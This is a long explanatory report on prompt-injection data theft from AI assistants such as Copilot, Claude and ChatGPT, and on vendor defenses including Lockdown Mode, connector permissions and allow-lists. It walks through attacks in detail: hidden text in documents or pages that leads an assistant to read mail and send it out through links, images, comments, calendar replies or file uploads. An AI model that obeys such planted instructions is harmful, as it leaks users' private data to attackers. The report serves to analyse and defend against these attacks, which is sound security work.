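Microsoft made the smallest of these removals in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. The researcher Adam Logue put hidden instructions in an Excel document. According to daily.dev's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Arbitrary Data Exfiltration via Mermaid Diagrams*, a summary of his write-up, Copilot then retrieved recent emails, encoded them, and placed them in a link behind what looked like a login button. The button was part of a diagram in Mermaid, a notation that turns lines of text into charts. Clicking the button sent the emails to the attacker's server.

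Microsoft removed the ability to interact with such diagrams. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* dates the fix to September 2025 or earlier and describes it as removing interactive hyperlinks. Users lost very little, because Copilot could still draw diagrams and people rarely need to click on a flowchart. The channel it closed was also weaker than the one in GitHub's assistant, because Logue's attack required the user to click.

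Researchers found other ways to get data out of Microsoft's Copilot products before and after this change. In June 2025, Willison (2025) described an attack, known as EchoLeak, on a version of Microsoft 365 Copilot that displayed links only to approved internal targets. Microsoft had forgotten to apply this rule to one of Markdown's link formats. Rehberger, who had shown that email could be stolen through ChatGPT plugins, got data out through Copilot's preview of web code. He reported the flaw to Microsoft in 2025, and Microsoft has since patched it, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*.

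Two more cases followed in 2026. In one, Microsoft let Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks, send email to the user's own inbox without approval. This in effect recreated the image channel, even though the messages went only to the user. Willison noted in May that they could contain images from outside servers, so opening one could send an attacker a link for downloading the user's files.

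The other attack exploited an allow-list that let Microsoft 365 Copilot load images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that if the image address asked Bing to search using a picture on the attacker's server, Bing would fetch the picture and pass on the stolen text in the process. Bing was working as intended, but it forwarded requests to any server. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* says that Microsoft has fixed the flaw and that nobody has reported its use in a real attack.

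None of these cases used a diagram, so they don't show that removing diagram links failed. They show that one removal is weak evidence that a product with many ways to display content is safe. Microsoft's engineers could close a channel quickly once they knew about it, but they were learning about the channels from outside researchers, and an attacker needs only one unreported channel. The risk also returns when a vendor adds features, as happened with Cowork's email.

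### Removing memory instead of a channel

Much of the commentary on Paul's attack focused on Claude's memory, because the stolen details came from there. Anthropic could have responded by removing memory, or by disabling it whenever Claude opens web pages. OpenAI's GPTs already work without saved memories.

In *The Read-Only Lie*, the blogger dyb argues that the emphasis on memory was a mistake and that the covert channel was the real problem. This seems right for Claude. Without memory, a fresh conversation would have given Paul's site little to steal, but a user who had uploaded a contract or described an illness earlier in the same conversation would have been just as exposed. Removing the links protects the contract as well as the memories. It also inconveniences fewer people than removing memory would, because many want an assistant that remembers them, while few depend on it to follow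 links from one page to the next.

Removing memory makes more sense when the product needs the channels through which data could leak. A browsing agent has to open addresses its user never typed, and often has to fill in forms, so the vendor cannot close every channel without ending the product. Keeping memories out of the agent's sessions at least leaves an attacker less to steal. It may also prevent attacks from persisting. In his Copilot research, Rehberger combined memory with exfiltration in a persistent attack. Instructions that reach an assistant's memory can affect conversations long after the hostile document is gone.

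### Testing a removal

Removing a capability has a practical advantage over training a model to resist attacks: an outsider can check it. A tester can put up a page with a link, ask the assistant to follow it, and watch the server's records. If even one request appears, the removal has failed. Testing a model's resistance, by contrast, can only estimate how often attacks succeed. The link test's result should also still hold if the model changes, as long as the surrounding software stays the same.

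A test covers only the route that the tester tries. Willison's experiment in September 2025 gave a correct result for constructed addresses, but the tool still leaked through links on fetched pages. A vendor can do better by listing every way its software can cause a request to an outside server, including images, previews, diagrams, redirects and messages, and testing each one. The EchoLeak case suggests that the list has to cover individual link formats.

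How much users lose also depends on how narrowly the vendor restricts the feature. In the 2025 demonstration against Notion, the agent passed a web address containing client data to its search tool. As a short-term fix, Willison suggested that Notion make the tool accept only search terms, not web addresses. Users would still have had web search, and most would not have noticed the difference. Turning off web search entirely would have blocked the same route for leaking data, but users would have lost much more, and an organisation would have been more likely to demand the feature back.

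A removal can also be fast, because the vendor changes software on its own servers and users don't have to install an update. Deciding to remove something may take longer. GitHub's fix came about two months after Mayraz found the flaw, and until then anyone else who thought of the same attack could still have used images to carry it out.

### Link-following in Anthropic's developer tools

Anthropic's removal applied to the Claude chat product. Companies that build their own software on Claude use a separate version of web_fetch, which still allows links from previously fetched pages by default, according to Anthropic's current documentation (Chinese edition, *網頁擷取工具*). Developers can use the url_sources setting to exclude these links while keeping addresses from search results, which comes close to the rule that now applies in chat.

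On 7 October 2026 Anthropic limited web_fetch in Managed Agents, its service for running agents on behalf of developers, to addresses that have already appeared in the session. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that this reduces the risk of exfiltration, and it stops an agent from fetching an address it composed itself. But, as in the chat product, the agent can still use addresses from pages it fetched earlier, which Paul had exploited there three months before. The developer tool also refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or key the user did not supply, but when a site collects a secret one letter at a time, no single address contains the whole secret.

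There are reasons to treat developers differently. An agent that gathers public information may hold no private data, and much of its job is following links. Anthropic has also warned developers about using web fetch where Claude handles untrusted content alongside sensitive data, and has told them that some risk remains even with the limits on addresses. Since 20 October, an organisation's administrators have been able to turn web fetch off or restrict it to chosen domains. A company that builds a customer service agent with access to its clients' records can therefore close this channel, provided its developers know it is open.

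## Lockdown Mode, which switches off a group of features

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode closes or narrows several of ChatGPT's outbound channels together, but only for accounts that turn it on. Microsoft closed such channels in its Copilot products one at a time, often after an outside researcher had found one. OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, at first for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June it extended the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves.

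The mode is optional on every plan. Personal users turn it on in their security settings, and administrators of managed workspaces assign it to members through a role. It addresses only the last of the three conditions for data theft, a way to send the data out.

### The channels it closes

OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the features that the mode turns off or limits. Each gives an attacker a different way to receive data.

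| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | Requests to live web addresses |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT may not fetch or display them | Image requests, which need no click |
| Deep research, which reads many pages to write a report | Off | A long series of page requests |
| Agent mode, which operates websites | Off | Page requests, forms and messages on live sites |
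| Code in Canvas, a workspace for drafts and programs | Users cannot grant it network access | Requests made by code the model wrote |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off | Requests to the server that holds the file |
| Apps on personal and self-serve Business accounts | No live access or write actions that conflict with the mode's protections | Queries to outside services, and changes that other people can see |

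OpenAI says it turns a feature off completely in Lockdown Mode when it cannot give strong deterministic guarantees that data will be safe. Search still works in a reduced form because OpenAI can answer from pages it has already stored. Agent mode is off because an agent has to send data out, for example to a restaurant when it books a table. Users can still upload and generate pictures, but they lose the shopping agents and Finances, which connects ChatGPT to bank accounts.

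Lockdown Mode's restrictions are deterministic, so they don't depend on how well the model follows its instructions. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of agents that hold a secret and can use tools, shows how much an instruction's effect can depend on its wording. A confidentiality policy that banned disclosure "in any form" cut the leak rate from 31.9% to zero, but the rate was 48.8% under a policy that named specific behaviours without that phrase.

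Blocking the request also helps because people rarely see a leak happen. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested assistants that automatically preview web addresses, and planted text triggered an outbound request about 89% of the time. Checks on the assistants' written answers missed 95% of the successful attacks because the answers looked harmless. These were test systems running locally, so the rates don't measure ChatGPT's behavior, but a user who reads only the answer would have the same difficulty noticing a leak with any assistant.

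### Browsing from a cache

ChatGPT checks the addresses it opens even when Lockdown Mode is off. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a separate crawler collects public web addresses. If an address is in that collection, ChatGPT can open it automatically. If not, the software tells the model to try another site or shows the user a warning. Because the crawler has no access to anyone's conversations, an address it found is unlikely to contain a particular user's bank messages, whereas one that the model has just composed might.

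This check is stricter than a list of trusted domains because it covers the whole address. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger called it a significant improvement but pointed out that small leaks remain possible through the choice of which public pages to open, as in Paul's attack on Claude.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads a copy of the page that OpenAI stored earlier, so the website's server receives no request when the model opens it. An attacker could prepare a page for every letter of the alphabet and get them all into OpenAI's cache, but could not see which ones the model read.

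With this kind of browsing, some pages are out of date and others are missing. According to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, ChatGPT can't retrieve a page that isn't in the index or cache, even when the user supplies the exact address. A page may be missing because it is new or rarely visited, or because the site blocks crawlers, requires a login or relies heavily on scripts. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh any particular page on a schedule, and ChatGPT can't always tell the user when it stored a copy. Someone asking for a train fare could therefore get last month's price with no date attached.

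OpenAI suggests that users paste in or upload whatever the cache lacks. This provides the information without a live request, but it gives hostile text another way to reach the model. The cache doesn't filter out hostile text. OpenAI acknowledges that stored pages can contain malicious instructions, and white text on a white background remains in the stored copy.

The cache doesn't cover links the user clicks, because the user's own browser opens them. Ordinary ChatGPT warns about links it can't verify. OpenAI's list of Lockdown Mode restrictions doesn't mention a stricter rule for these links.

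### A hostile document and a connected mailbox

Suppose Ana's employer has a managed ChatGPT workspace whose administrator lets ChatGPT read her work email but not send any. A supplier sends her a PDF quotation for a new boiler. She uploads it and asks whether the price is fair compared with earlier quotations in her mailbox. Hidden text in the PDF instructs the model to find the lowest rival price and send it to the supplier's website.

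With Lockdown Mode off, the model reads the hidden text and searches Ana's mail. The search attracts no attention because her own request called for one. If the model follows the hidden text, it tries to open an address on the supplier's website with the rival price written into the address. OpenAI's address check, called Safe Url in *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, should catch this. The software either shows Ana the data and asks her to confirm, or blocks the request and tells the model to find another way to do the task. The price leaks if she confirms. It could also leak gradually if the model opens a series of the supplier's public pages that together spell out the figure.

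With Lockdown Mode on, the model still reads the hidden text, searches the mail and finds the rival price, but the price stays in Ana's session. The cache has no page at the composed address. If the model requests one of the supplier's public pages, it gets a stored copy, and the supplier's server records nothing. An image in the answer would not get the price to the supplier either.

Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent the hidden text from affecting her decision. The text could also have included an instruction to describe the quotation as the cheapest she has received, and if the model follows it, she may buy the wrong boiler.

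If Ana did the same thing on a personal account, the model might not reach her mail at all. When the mode came to personal accounts in June, it let connectors use data that OpenAI had already copied from the connected service but blocked live access and write actions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026). OpenAI now says only that the mode blocks live access and write actions when they conflict with its protections, without listing which ones do.

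### Risk tiers and a shared folder

In a managed workspace, OpenAI lets administrators choose which apps, and which actions within them, are available in Lockdown Mode. The mode doesn't automatically turn off every app because some important work depends on them. OpenAI's guidance sorts the options into high risk and medium risk, with no low-risk tier.

The high tier, which OpenAI does not recommend for people in Lockdown Mode, includes every action in an untrusted app, even reading. A read action sends a query to whoever runs the app, and the query can contain private data. The tier also includes write actions in trusted apps if many people can see the result or the administrator isn't sure who can see it.

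OpenAI rates read actions in trusted apps as medium risk. They don't change anything an outsider could see, but they can supply the data an attacker wants, as Ana's mailbox did. Write actions in trusted apps are also medium risk if only trusted people can see the result, though OpenAI considers them riskier than reading.

The remaining medium-risk item is an index of company files that ChatGPT can search without contacting the service that stores them. In June OpenAI described such synced copies as lower risk for that reason. On 16 October 2026 it retired the connectors that administrators used to keep these copies, and its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* direct customers to apps that fetch from Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams in real time. Administrators can no longer choose a synced copy for those services, so they have to decide whether to allow live access.

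Now suppose Ana's administrator also lets ChatGPT add comments to shared documents. The administrator reasonably trusts the document app, which comes from a well-known company. The supplier's quotation is in a project folder that the supplier can also open. This time the hidden text is an instruction to record the lowest rival price in a comment on the quotation "for the file". The model finds the price in Ana's mail and writes the comment, which the supplier then reads.

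Every restriction on browsing and images is still in force, but the attack doesn't need a web request to the supplier because one permitted write action gives it a way to send data out. If the workspace requires approval for comments, the prompt might give Ana a chance to stop it.

OpenAI's guidance would put this action in the high tier, since an outsider can see the result. The administrator, who decides which apps and actions ChatGPT may use, can't easily know this in advance, because Ana and her colleagues decide who can open a folder. If someone shares the folder with the supplier, a medium-risk action becomes high risk without any change to ChatGPT's settings.

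A write action can leak information without containing any text. If ChatGPT is allowed to answer calendar invitations, the supplier could send Ana ten of them and use the hidden text to control which ones the model accepts, so that the pattern of replies encodes the information. Ten yes-or-no replies carry 10 bits, enough for any three-digit number. An administrator who checks only whether an action can send a message would miss this.

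### Memory, single chats and Codex

Lockdown Mode does not change memory, file uploads or the ability to share a conversation. Memory matters most in combination with the option, on personal accounts, to turn the mode off for one chat and leave it on for the rest. If ChatGPT saves something private from a protected chat to memory, it may be available in an unprotected one. A hostile document might also get an instruction into memory while the mode is on, and the model might act on it once live browsing is back. Rehberger's persistent attack on Copilot also used memory, although nobody appears to have demonstrated such an attack against Lockdown Mode.

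The switch that turns Lockdown Mode off for a single chat makes the mode more practical, since a user who needs today's news can keep protection in other chats. But people will tend to turn the mode off when they want ChatGPT to read something new from the web, which is also when hostile text is likely to arrive. Users who have the mode through a workspace role have less freedom, because a workspace owner has to remove them or their group from the role to restore a capability it restricts.

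Turning on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT does not affect network access in Codex, which has its own protections. In a blog post on Codex's command-line version, Vaughan (2026) writes that the operating system confines the commands Codex runs and that web searches use a cache by default. He considers the operating system's limits harder to get around than Lockdown Mode's. However, developers can still grant Codex network access.

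The border between Codex and ChatGPT has also become less clear. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that works across a user's apps and files, sometimes for hours. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as having Codex technology built in. Work has since replaced agent mode, which is no longer available, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. The Lockdown Mode page still lists agent mode as off and doesn't mention Work. OpenAI may well restrict Work in the same way, but the list doesn't show this, so a customer should test whether it does before relying on Lockdown Mode.

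### The dispute over making it optional

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, wrote that Lockdown Mode "looks really good to me". He liked that it cuts off the outbound channel deterministically rather than asking another AI system, which an attacker could also fool, to judge each request. But he inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a sufficiently determined attempt to steal data.

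OpenAI's announcement largely supports him. It says that some features with network access carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, and OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some of them on the same day. OpenAI disagrees with him about who needs more protection. The announcement says the mode is meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and is "not necessary for most users". After the June release, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that the loss of function was worthwhile for people who are at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle.

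The last of these criteria covers far more people than the first two. An attacker may study an executive and write an injection for them, but hidden text on a public page reaches anyone whose assistant reads it. Ana is not prominent, but her mailbox contains messages from her bank. Whether she needs Lockdown Mode depends on how often such attacks occur and how often the ordinary safeguards fail, and OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for either.

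OpenAI has become less reassuring about the risk of prompt injection. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* called the mode a "band-aid" and quoted an FAQ in which OpenAI said that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". In its current answer to the same question, OpenAI calls prompt injection a known security risk and no longer says that it isn't a major one.

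Some evidence favours the default settings. *The Framing Gap* reports that the ordinary ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while the model accessed through OpenAI's API leaked in up to 100% of trials. The researchers couldn't determine which part of the product made the difference. If the trials were independent, zero leaks in 48 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6% (at 95% confidence). The result suggests that casual theft is difficult, but it doesn't refute Willison's claim about determined attackers.

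OpenAI has a good case against turning on the whole mode for everyone. Most people would lose current search results, web images and agents to block an attack they may never face, and many would probably turn it off. The case against turning on individual parts is weaker. Codex's command-line tool already searches from a cache by default. So do some ChatGPT workspaces in regulated industries, which can have cached search without the rest of Lockdown Mode. Personal users have a single switch, so someone who would accept older search results has to give up deep research as well.

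OpenAI has not published figures on how many people use Lockdown Mode, and no independent test of it appears to exist. A researcher could easily test part of it by publishing a web page, waiting for OpenAI to store it, asking ChatGPT to open it with the mode on, and checking whether the server receives a request. Testing combinations of permitted apps would take much longer, and OpenAI names unforeseen combinations of features as one way data could still get out.

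## Default settings and administrator controls in workplace assistants

Lockdown Mode protects only the accounts that someone has put in it. In most workplaces, what an attacker can do through an assistant depends on more ordinary settings: which connectors are on, who may use them, and which actions they allow. The vendor chooses the defaults, and an administrator can usually change them.

### How a connector becomes usable

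In a training course for administrators, Anthropic says that Claude can reach data through a connector only if an owner of the organisation's account has added the connector, the employee's role includes it, and the employee has signed in to the connected service. Signing in authorises Claude to act as the employee. Owners can then restrict what the connector does, for example by letting Claude search email but not send it.

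ChatGPT has a similar sequence with more parts. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* treats installing a plugin and access to its app as separate permissions, so an employee can have a plugin installed without being able to use its app. Some actions in Outlook, Teams and SharePoint also need consent from the organisation's Microsoft administrator, who is often not the ChatGPT administrator. Microsoft shows all the requested permissions to that person, who must accept them all or cancel.

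A connector can reach only what the signed-in employee can open. If Ana can't open the payroll folder, neither can an assistant that works through her account. This stops employees from using the assistant to read each other's files, but it does less against prompt injection, because an attacker who controls the model gets access to everything Ana can open. A custom connector with a shared credential can reach everything that credential opens, regardless of which employee is using it.

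Some organisations remove the individual sign-in. Under what Anthropic calls enterprise-managed authorization, everyone in the chosen groups gets the connector automatically at their first login. This guarantees that the connector is live for everyone meant to have it. But it also removes a default that protected people who had no use for the connector, such as employees who would never have linked their mailbox themselves.

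### Where the settings can stop an attack

PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* gives an example with two common connectors. A company's assistant can read internal articles in Confluence and read and answer customers' support tickets in Zendesk. A customer files a ticket containing hidden instructions. The model reads the ticket, fetches a confidential article and posts it as a reply, which the customer then reads.

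If the administrator leaves Zendesk off, the ticket never reaches the model. If only Confluence is off, the ticket arrives but the model can't fetch the article. Administrators can also use role settings to block Confluence for part of the staff, so that an article can't leak through a support worker whose role lacks access. A support worker who never linked a Confluence account may prevent the leak by accident.

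The administrator could also keep both connectors and block only the reply. In Claude, a blocked tool is absent from the list of tools the model receives. Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* describes a role that can search Jira, a system for tracking tasks, but do nothing else there. If someone asks Claude to create a Jira ticket, it answers that it has no tool for that. Hidden instructions can't change which tools the model has, so the block is deterministic. The model may still follow the customer's instructions and fetch the article, but it can't post the article to the ticket.

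OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes a finer control for Enterprise customers, called a parameter constraint, which limits what the model may put into a tool call. An administrator can let ChatGPT send email only to addresses in the company's own domain, which closes one route for sending data out. An administrator can also limit searches to messages from approved senders, which keeps a stranger's message and any instructions in it out of the results. But a colleague may forward the stranger's message, and the domain rule would have let through the resignation letter that OpenAI's testers got Atlas to send.

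These settings cover connectors, but PromptArmor points out that built-in web browsing can both bring in hostile text and send data out before anyone has added a connector. An administrator who blocks replies in Zendesk therefore also has to know which addresses the assistant can open.

### What vendors switch on

| Product | If nobody changes the settings | What administrators can set |
|---|---|---|
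| ChatGPT Business | Apps are on | Which apps the workspace can use |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | New workspaces start with a selected set of apps on; other new apps are generally off | Apps by role, read and write actions, and what happens to actions added later |
| Claude connectors on Team and Enterprise plans | Off until an owner adds them | Allow, require approval or block, for each tool; on Enterprise plans also by role |
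| Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks | On, but off in organisations that have enabled HIPAA, the setting for US health data | On or off for the organisation |
| ServiceNow's injection detection | On for most AI features; blocks and logs at medium severity | Whether to block or only log, and how sensitive the detector is |

PromptArmor says apps in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu are off until an administrator enables each one. According to OpenAI, this is no longer entirely true of new workspaces, but the change doesn't apply to existing or Healthcare workspaces. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, PromptArmor lists a switch for each connected source and a staged rollout that shows the source only to chosen users at first.

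OpenAI lets administrators allow an app's read actions and withhold its write actions, or choose actions one by one where the app supports it. Separate settings control how often ChatGPT must ask before acting. The default, "Allow low-risk actions", lets ChatGPT go ahead with low-risk actions, but it may ask about or refuse riskier ones. Anthropic gives owners three choices for each tool: always allow, needs approval, or blocked. Members can't override the owner's choice.

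*Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2026) describes a detector from ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to run internal services such as IT support. The detector looks for injection attempts and can block the model's response when it finds one. An administrator can set it to flag the slightest hint of manipulation, only clear cases, or only near-certain ones. Unlike a blocked Jira tool, which stays blocked whether or not anyone notices an attack, the detector can only block attacks it recognises. If the administrator chooses to log attacks without blocking them, the user still sees the model's response, and the log only helps someone investigate later.

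By default, the detector does not cover some features, including custom skills, and administrators have to configure detection for these themselves. A skill that a company builds, the only feature ServiceNow's engineers did not design, therefore starts without detection.

The vendors' defaults tend to be looser for smaller customers. OpenAI turns on apps by default for Business workspaces and usually leaves them off for Enterprise. When it merged its Google document apps in March 2026, the new Drive actions started on for Business and off for Enterprise and Edu. Anthropic gives the environment where Claude runs code no outside network access by default in new Enterprise organisations, but on Team plans the code can reach package managers, the services from which programmers download software. Anthropic's *Personal connectors* explains that members of any Team organisation can have Claude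 use their own linked tools in Slack channels without administrator setup, although Claude asks before it starts.

Vendors have a commercial reason to enable apps by default. A company of twelve people may have nobody whose job is to enable them, and a product that arrives with everything off would look broken. But the same company is also the least likely to have someone who will turn off the apps it doesn't need.

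### How much a default changes

Suppose a vendor ships the same risky feature, with the same controls, to 1,000 workspaces, and only 10% of them ever change a setting. The feature will be live in 900 workspaces if it is on by default, but in only 100 if it is off by default.

More generally, if a share *p* of workspaces change the setting, the feature is live in 1,000 × (1 − *p*) of them when it ships on and 1,000 × *p* when it ships off. With *p* at 30%, that is 700 and 300 workspaces. At 50%, the number is the same under either default. The default therefore matters most for the least attentive customers, which makes the looser settings for small organisations harder to defend.

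The example makes a cautious default look better than it would be in practice, because some workspaces use a feature more than others. The 100 that switch it on are probably among the heaviest users. If they would account for half of all use with the feature on by default, turning it off by default halves the exposure instead of cutting it by eight-ninths.

Older software offers a partial test of safer defaults. AutoRun, a Windows feature, let a USB stick add its own program to the menu that appeared when someone plugged the stick in, and worms disguised that entry as the ordinary option to open a folder. Microsoft removed this behaviour for USB sticks in Windows 7, and from 2009 it offered the same change to Windows XP and Vista users as an optional download. In February 2011 it began delivering the change to them through automatic updates. That June, Microsoft's malware researchers reported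 that by May, infections per scanned computer by malware that abused AutoRun were 59% below the 2010 rate on XP and 74% below it on Vista.

Anyone who wanted the change could have installed it more than a year earlier, so most of the benefit probably came from reaching people who would never have looked for it. The figures compare two periods without a control group, so other factors may have contributed. The malware didn't disappear. Conficker, one of the best-known worms to use AutoRun, could also spread across networks by exploiting a flaw in Windows and guessing weak passwords.

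The blocking of Office macros is a clearer example of attackers changing their methods. A macro is a small program inside a document. Until 2022, someone who opened a document from the internet saw a warning with a button that turned its macros on, and attackers wrote documents to persuade people to click it. Microsoft announced in February 2022 that Office would block such macros and remove the button. The rollout began in April, but Microsoft paused it in July after customer feedback and resumed it later that month.

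The email security firm Proofpoint reported in July 2022 that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while their use of container files, such as ISO and RAR archives, and Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. Containers helped attackers because Office relied on a mark that Windows added to files downloaded from the internet, and a document inside a container did not always receive that mark.

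Much of the fall came before most people had the new default, so attackers seem to have reacted to Microsoft's announcements as well as to the block. The two percentages don't show whether attacks fell overall, since a 175% rise from a small base may add far fewer attacks than a 66% fall from a large one removes. They do show that counting only attacks through the closed route would exaggerate the benefit.

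Both cases suggest that a vendor could prevent many prompt injection attacks by shipping a connector switched off, and that some attackers would then move to whatever remained on. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because few people missed AutoRun on USB sticks and most had no need for macros in documents from strangers, whereas many organisations buy a workplace assistant to read their email and files. Far more than 10% will therefore probably turn those connectors on.

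### Microsoft's agent features for Windows

The experimental agent features that Microsoft previewed in Windows 11 in late 2025 were off by default, and only an administrator could turn them on. They let an AI agent work in a separate session with its own Windows account, and gave it a way to use the user's Documents, Downloads and similar folders. Microsoft warned in its documentation that hostile text in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and lead it to steal data or install malware. It advised people to enable the features only if they understood the security implications.

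In November 2025, Ars Technica reported criticism of Microsoft's optional AI features and the warning that accompanied them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont compared the features to macros, which were also useful but gave attackers a way into Windows for decades. Other critics doubted that ordinary users could act on the warning and thought it served mainly to protect Microsoft. Some also worried that the features wouldn't stay optional, since vendors had often made optional AI features the default later.

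The doubts about the warning apply mostly to people who turn the features on. The switch was off by default, which protected everyone else whether or not they had read the documentation. But it covered the whole computer, so an administrator who turned the features on exposed everyone who used the machine. The worry about later changes is harder to answer, because a default protects people only as long as the vendor keeps it.

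### Allow-lists that contain a way out

Some defaults allow a feature but limit where it can send data. Claude Cowork, for example, lets the code it runs contact only a list of approved domains. Willison reports that in January 2026 PromptArmor found a way to steal files through one of these domains, which belonged to Anthropic's own API, the service through which software uses Claude. PromptArmor planted instructions for the agent to upload the user's files to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's API key, which put the files in the attacker's account, where the attacker could download them.

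Anthropic's domain was a reasonable one to trust in an Anthropic product, and unlike the domain in the Salesforce case, it had not lapsed. But the list controlled only which server received the files, not whose account they ended up in. To prevent this attack, a rule would also have to check the key or block access to the storage service. The same risk may apply to any package manager that Team customers' code can contact by default and that accepts uploads from anyone with an account.

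The default list of allowed sites in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, failed more simply, because it included webhook.site, the request-recording service that PromptArmor used in its November 2025 attack. PromptArmor planted instructions in one-pixel type on a page presented as a guide to connecting with Oracle's business software. The instructions said that a tool could draw a diagram of the user's project if it received some code and the user's Amazon access keys. They directed the model to write these into a webhook.site address and open it in Antigravity's browser.

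Developers use webhook.site to check what their programs send, which may be why Google allowed it. A shorter list of allowed sites would have interrupted some of their work. Google had already listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue in Antigravity and was working on a fix. Willison advised developers to assume that keys might leak and to give coding agents only keys for test accounts with strict spending limits. An administrator can follow this advice without knowing which allowed site is unsafe.

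An organisation that wants to check its domain allowlists has to look in several places. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* gives separate locations for Claude's chat product, for Claude Code on the user's computer and in the cloud, and for Codex on the user's computer and in the cloud. Removing a domain from one of these five lists does not affect the others.

### Actions and defaults that change later

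An app's developer may add actions after an administrator has approved the app. OpenAI lets administrators decide in advance whether to enable all new actions, only new read actions, or none. However, according to OpenAI, selecting the box for an app's read actions also selects the option to enable future read actions. Selecting both read and write actions enables every action the developer adds later.

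Suppose an administrator allows a mail app's read and write actions when writing means only saving drafts and adding labels. A year later the developer adds an action that forwards messages automatically. It becomes available without the administrator's approval, giving an attacker an outbound channel that did not exist when anyone last checked the settings. The option to disable new actions would have prevented this, but only if someone had selected it before the forwarding action was added, because it does not turn off actions that are already enabled.

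Claude's roles similarly let administrators set one level for all connectors, including those the organisation adds later. A new role starts at "Needs approval". But when Anthropic introduces connector permissions in an organisation, it gives every existing role "Always allow" for all connectors so that nobody loses access. The organisation's own limits on each tool still apply. If those are also permissive, a connector that an owner adds for one team is immediately available to every member whose role still has "Always allow" for all connectors.

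Vendors also change the defaults themselves. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July 2026, it was off on the web and on mobile for Enterprise and Edu workspaces during a two-week preview, then turned on automatically unless an administrator had opted out. OpenAI also changed the default for sharing plugins between colleagues. It listed the feature as disabled by default for Enterprise customers on 21 May 2026, and as available by default for eligible Enterprise customers on 5 June.

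Other features have stayed off by default, including tasks that run whenever a new email arrives, which administrators have to enable. When updated apps for Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox added new write actions in March 2026, OpenAI left the apps off until administrators had reviewed them. In August, Anthropic chose a more permissive default for Claude Code, replacing most approval prompts with automatic checks, but it published test results to support the change. Customers can't assume that a vendor that sets a cautious default for one feature will do the same for the next.

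Keeping up with changes to an assistant takes time. PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork securely*, a running log of changes to Claude, has more than 40 entries dated between 28 April and 29 May 2026. Not every entry in the log concerns security; one from June announces a dashboard for measuring how well connectors work. PromptArmor sells this kind of monitoring and has an interest in making the task look large, but someone still has to read the entries to find out which ones matter.

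### What administrators have to work out

The controls depend on administrators being able to tell dangerous permissions from harmless ones. Connectors make this difficult because their risks combine. Reading Confluence looks safe, and answering Zendesk tickets is routine work for support staff. An administrator who reviews the two requests separately, perhaps months apart, could reasonably approve both and make it possible for an attacker to steal internal articles.

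Restricting a connector to read actions reduces the damage an injection can do, because the model can no longer use it to delete files or send messages. But the label "read" can mislead. A read action still sends its query to the service's operator, so whether the restriction prevents a leak depends on who that operator is.

Even a careful administrator may misread a setting in ChatGPT, because an empty list has different effects in different apps and settings. If the list of email domains whose accounts may connect to an app is empty, every domain is allowed. An explicitly empty list of permitted shared drives in Google Drive blocks all shared drives. Clearing the lists of Microsoft Teams groups removes the restrictions those lists imposed. Each rule makes some sense alone, but an administrator who applied the Google Drive rule to another list could allow everything while trying to block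 it. OpenAI advises administrators to test one permitted and one restricted item after saving a change, which would catch this mistake.

A person with more than one role can end up with access that an administrator meant to block. Suppose a company creates a contractor role that blocks the email connector, but contractors also belong to the all-staff group, whose role allows it. Under Anthropic's rules the more permissive role applies, so the contractors can use the connector. OpenAI adopted the same principle for ordinary custom roles in August 2026, but it evaluates Lockdown Mode separately so that another role can't cancel it. ServiceNow's injection detector instead applies whichever is more protective, the system-wide setting or the individual skill's setting.

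The permissive rule makes it easy to give a few people an extra tool, but it makes a ban unreliable unless the administrator sets it for the whole organisation. Anthropic shows a warning when roles conflict and lets administrators look up what a given member can do. Testing the connector from an owner's account is unreliable because role limits apply only to members on custom roles, so a tool may work for the owner but not for other people, or the reverse.

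Some parts of the same product follow different rules. An administrator may require ChatGPT to ask before every action in conversations, while an agent that a colleague built for the workspace uses the approval settings its builder chose, within the limits of workspace policy. ChatGPT's controls on custom connectors don't directly govern the command-line version of Codex, though a security team that has carefully configured ChatGPT could easily believe it has covered both.

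### The pressure to switch things on

Administrators also hear mostly from people who want more access. On Claude's Team plan, members can ask an owner to add a connector using a request button that Anthropic turns on by default. The button is off by default on Enterprise plans. An owner can refuse a request and block further requests for the same connector, but that means turning down a colleague who has a use for it now because of an attack that may never happen.

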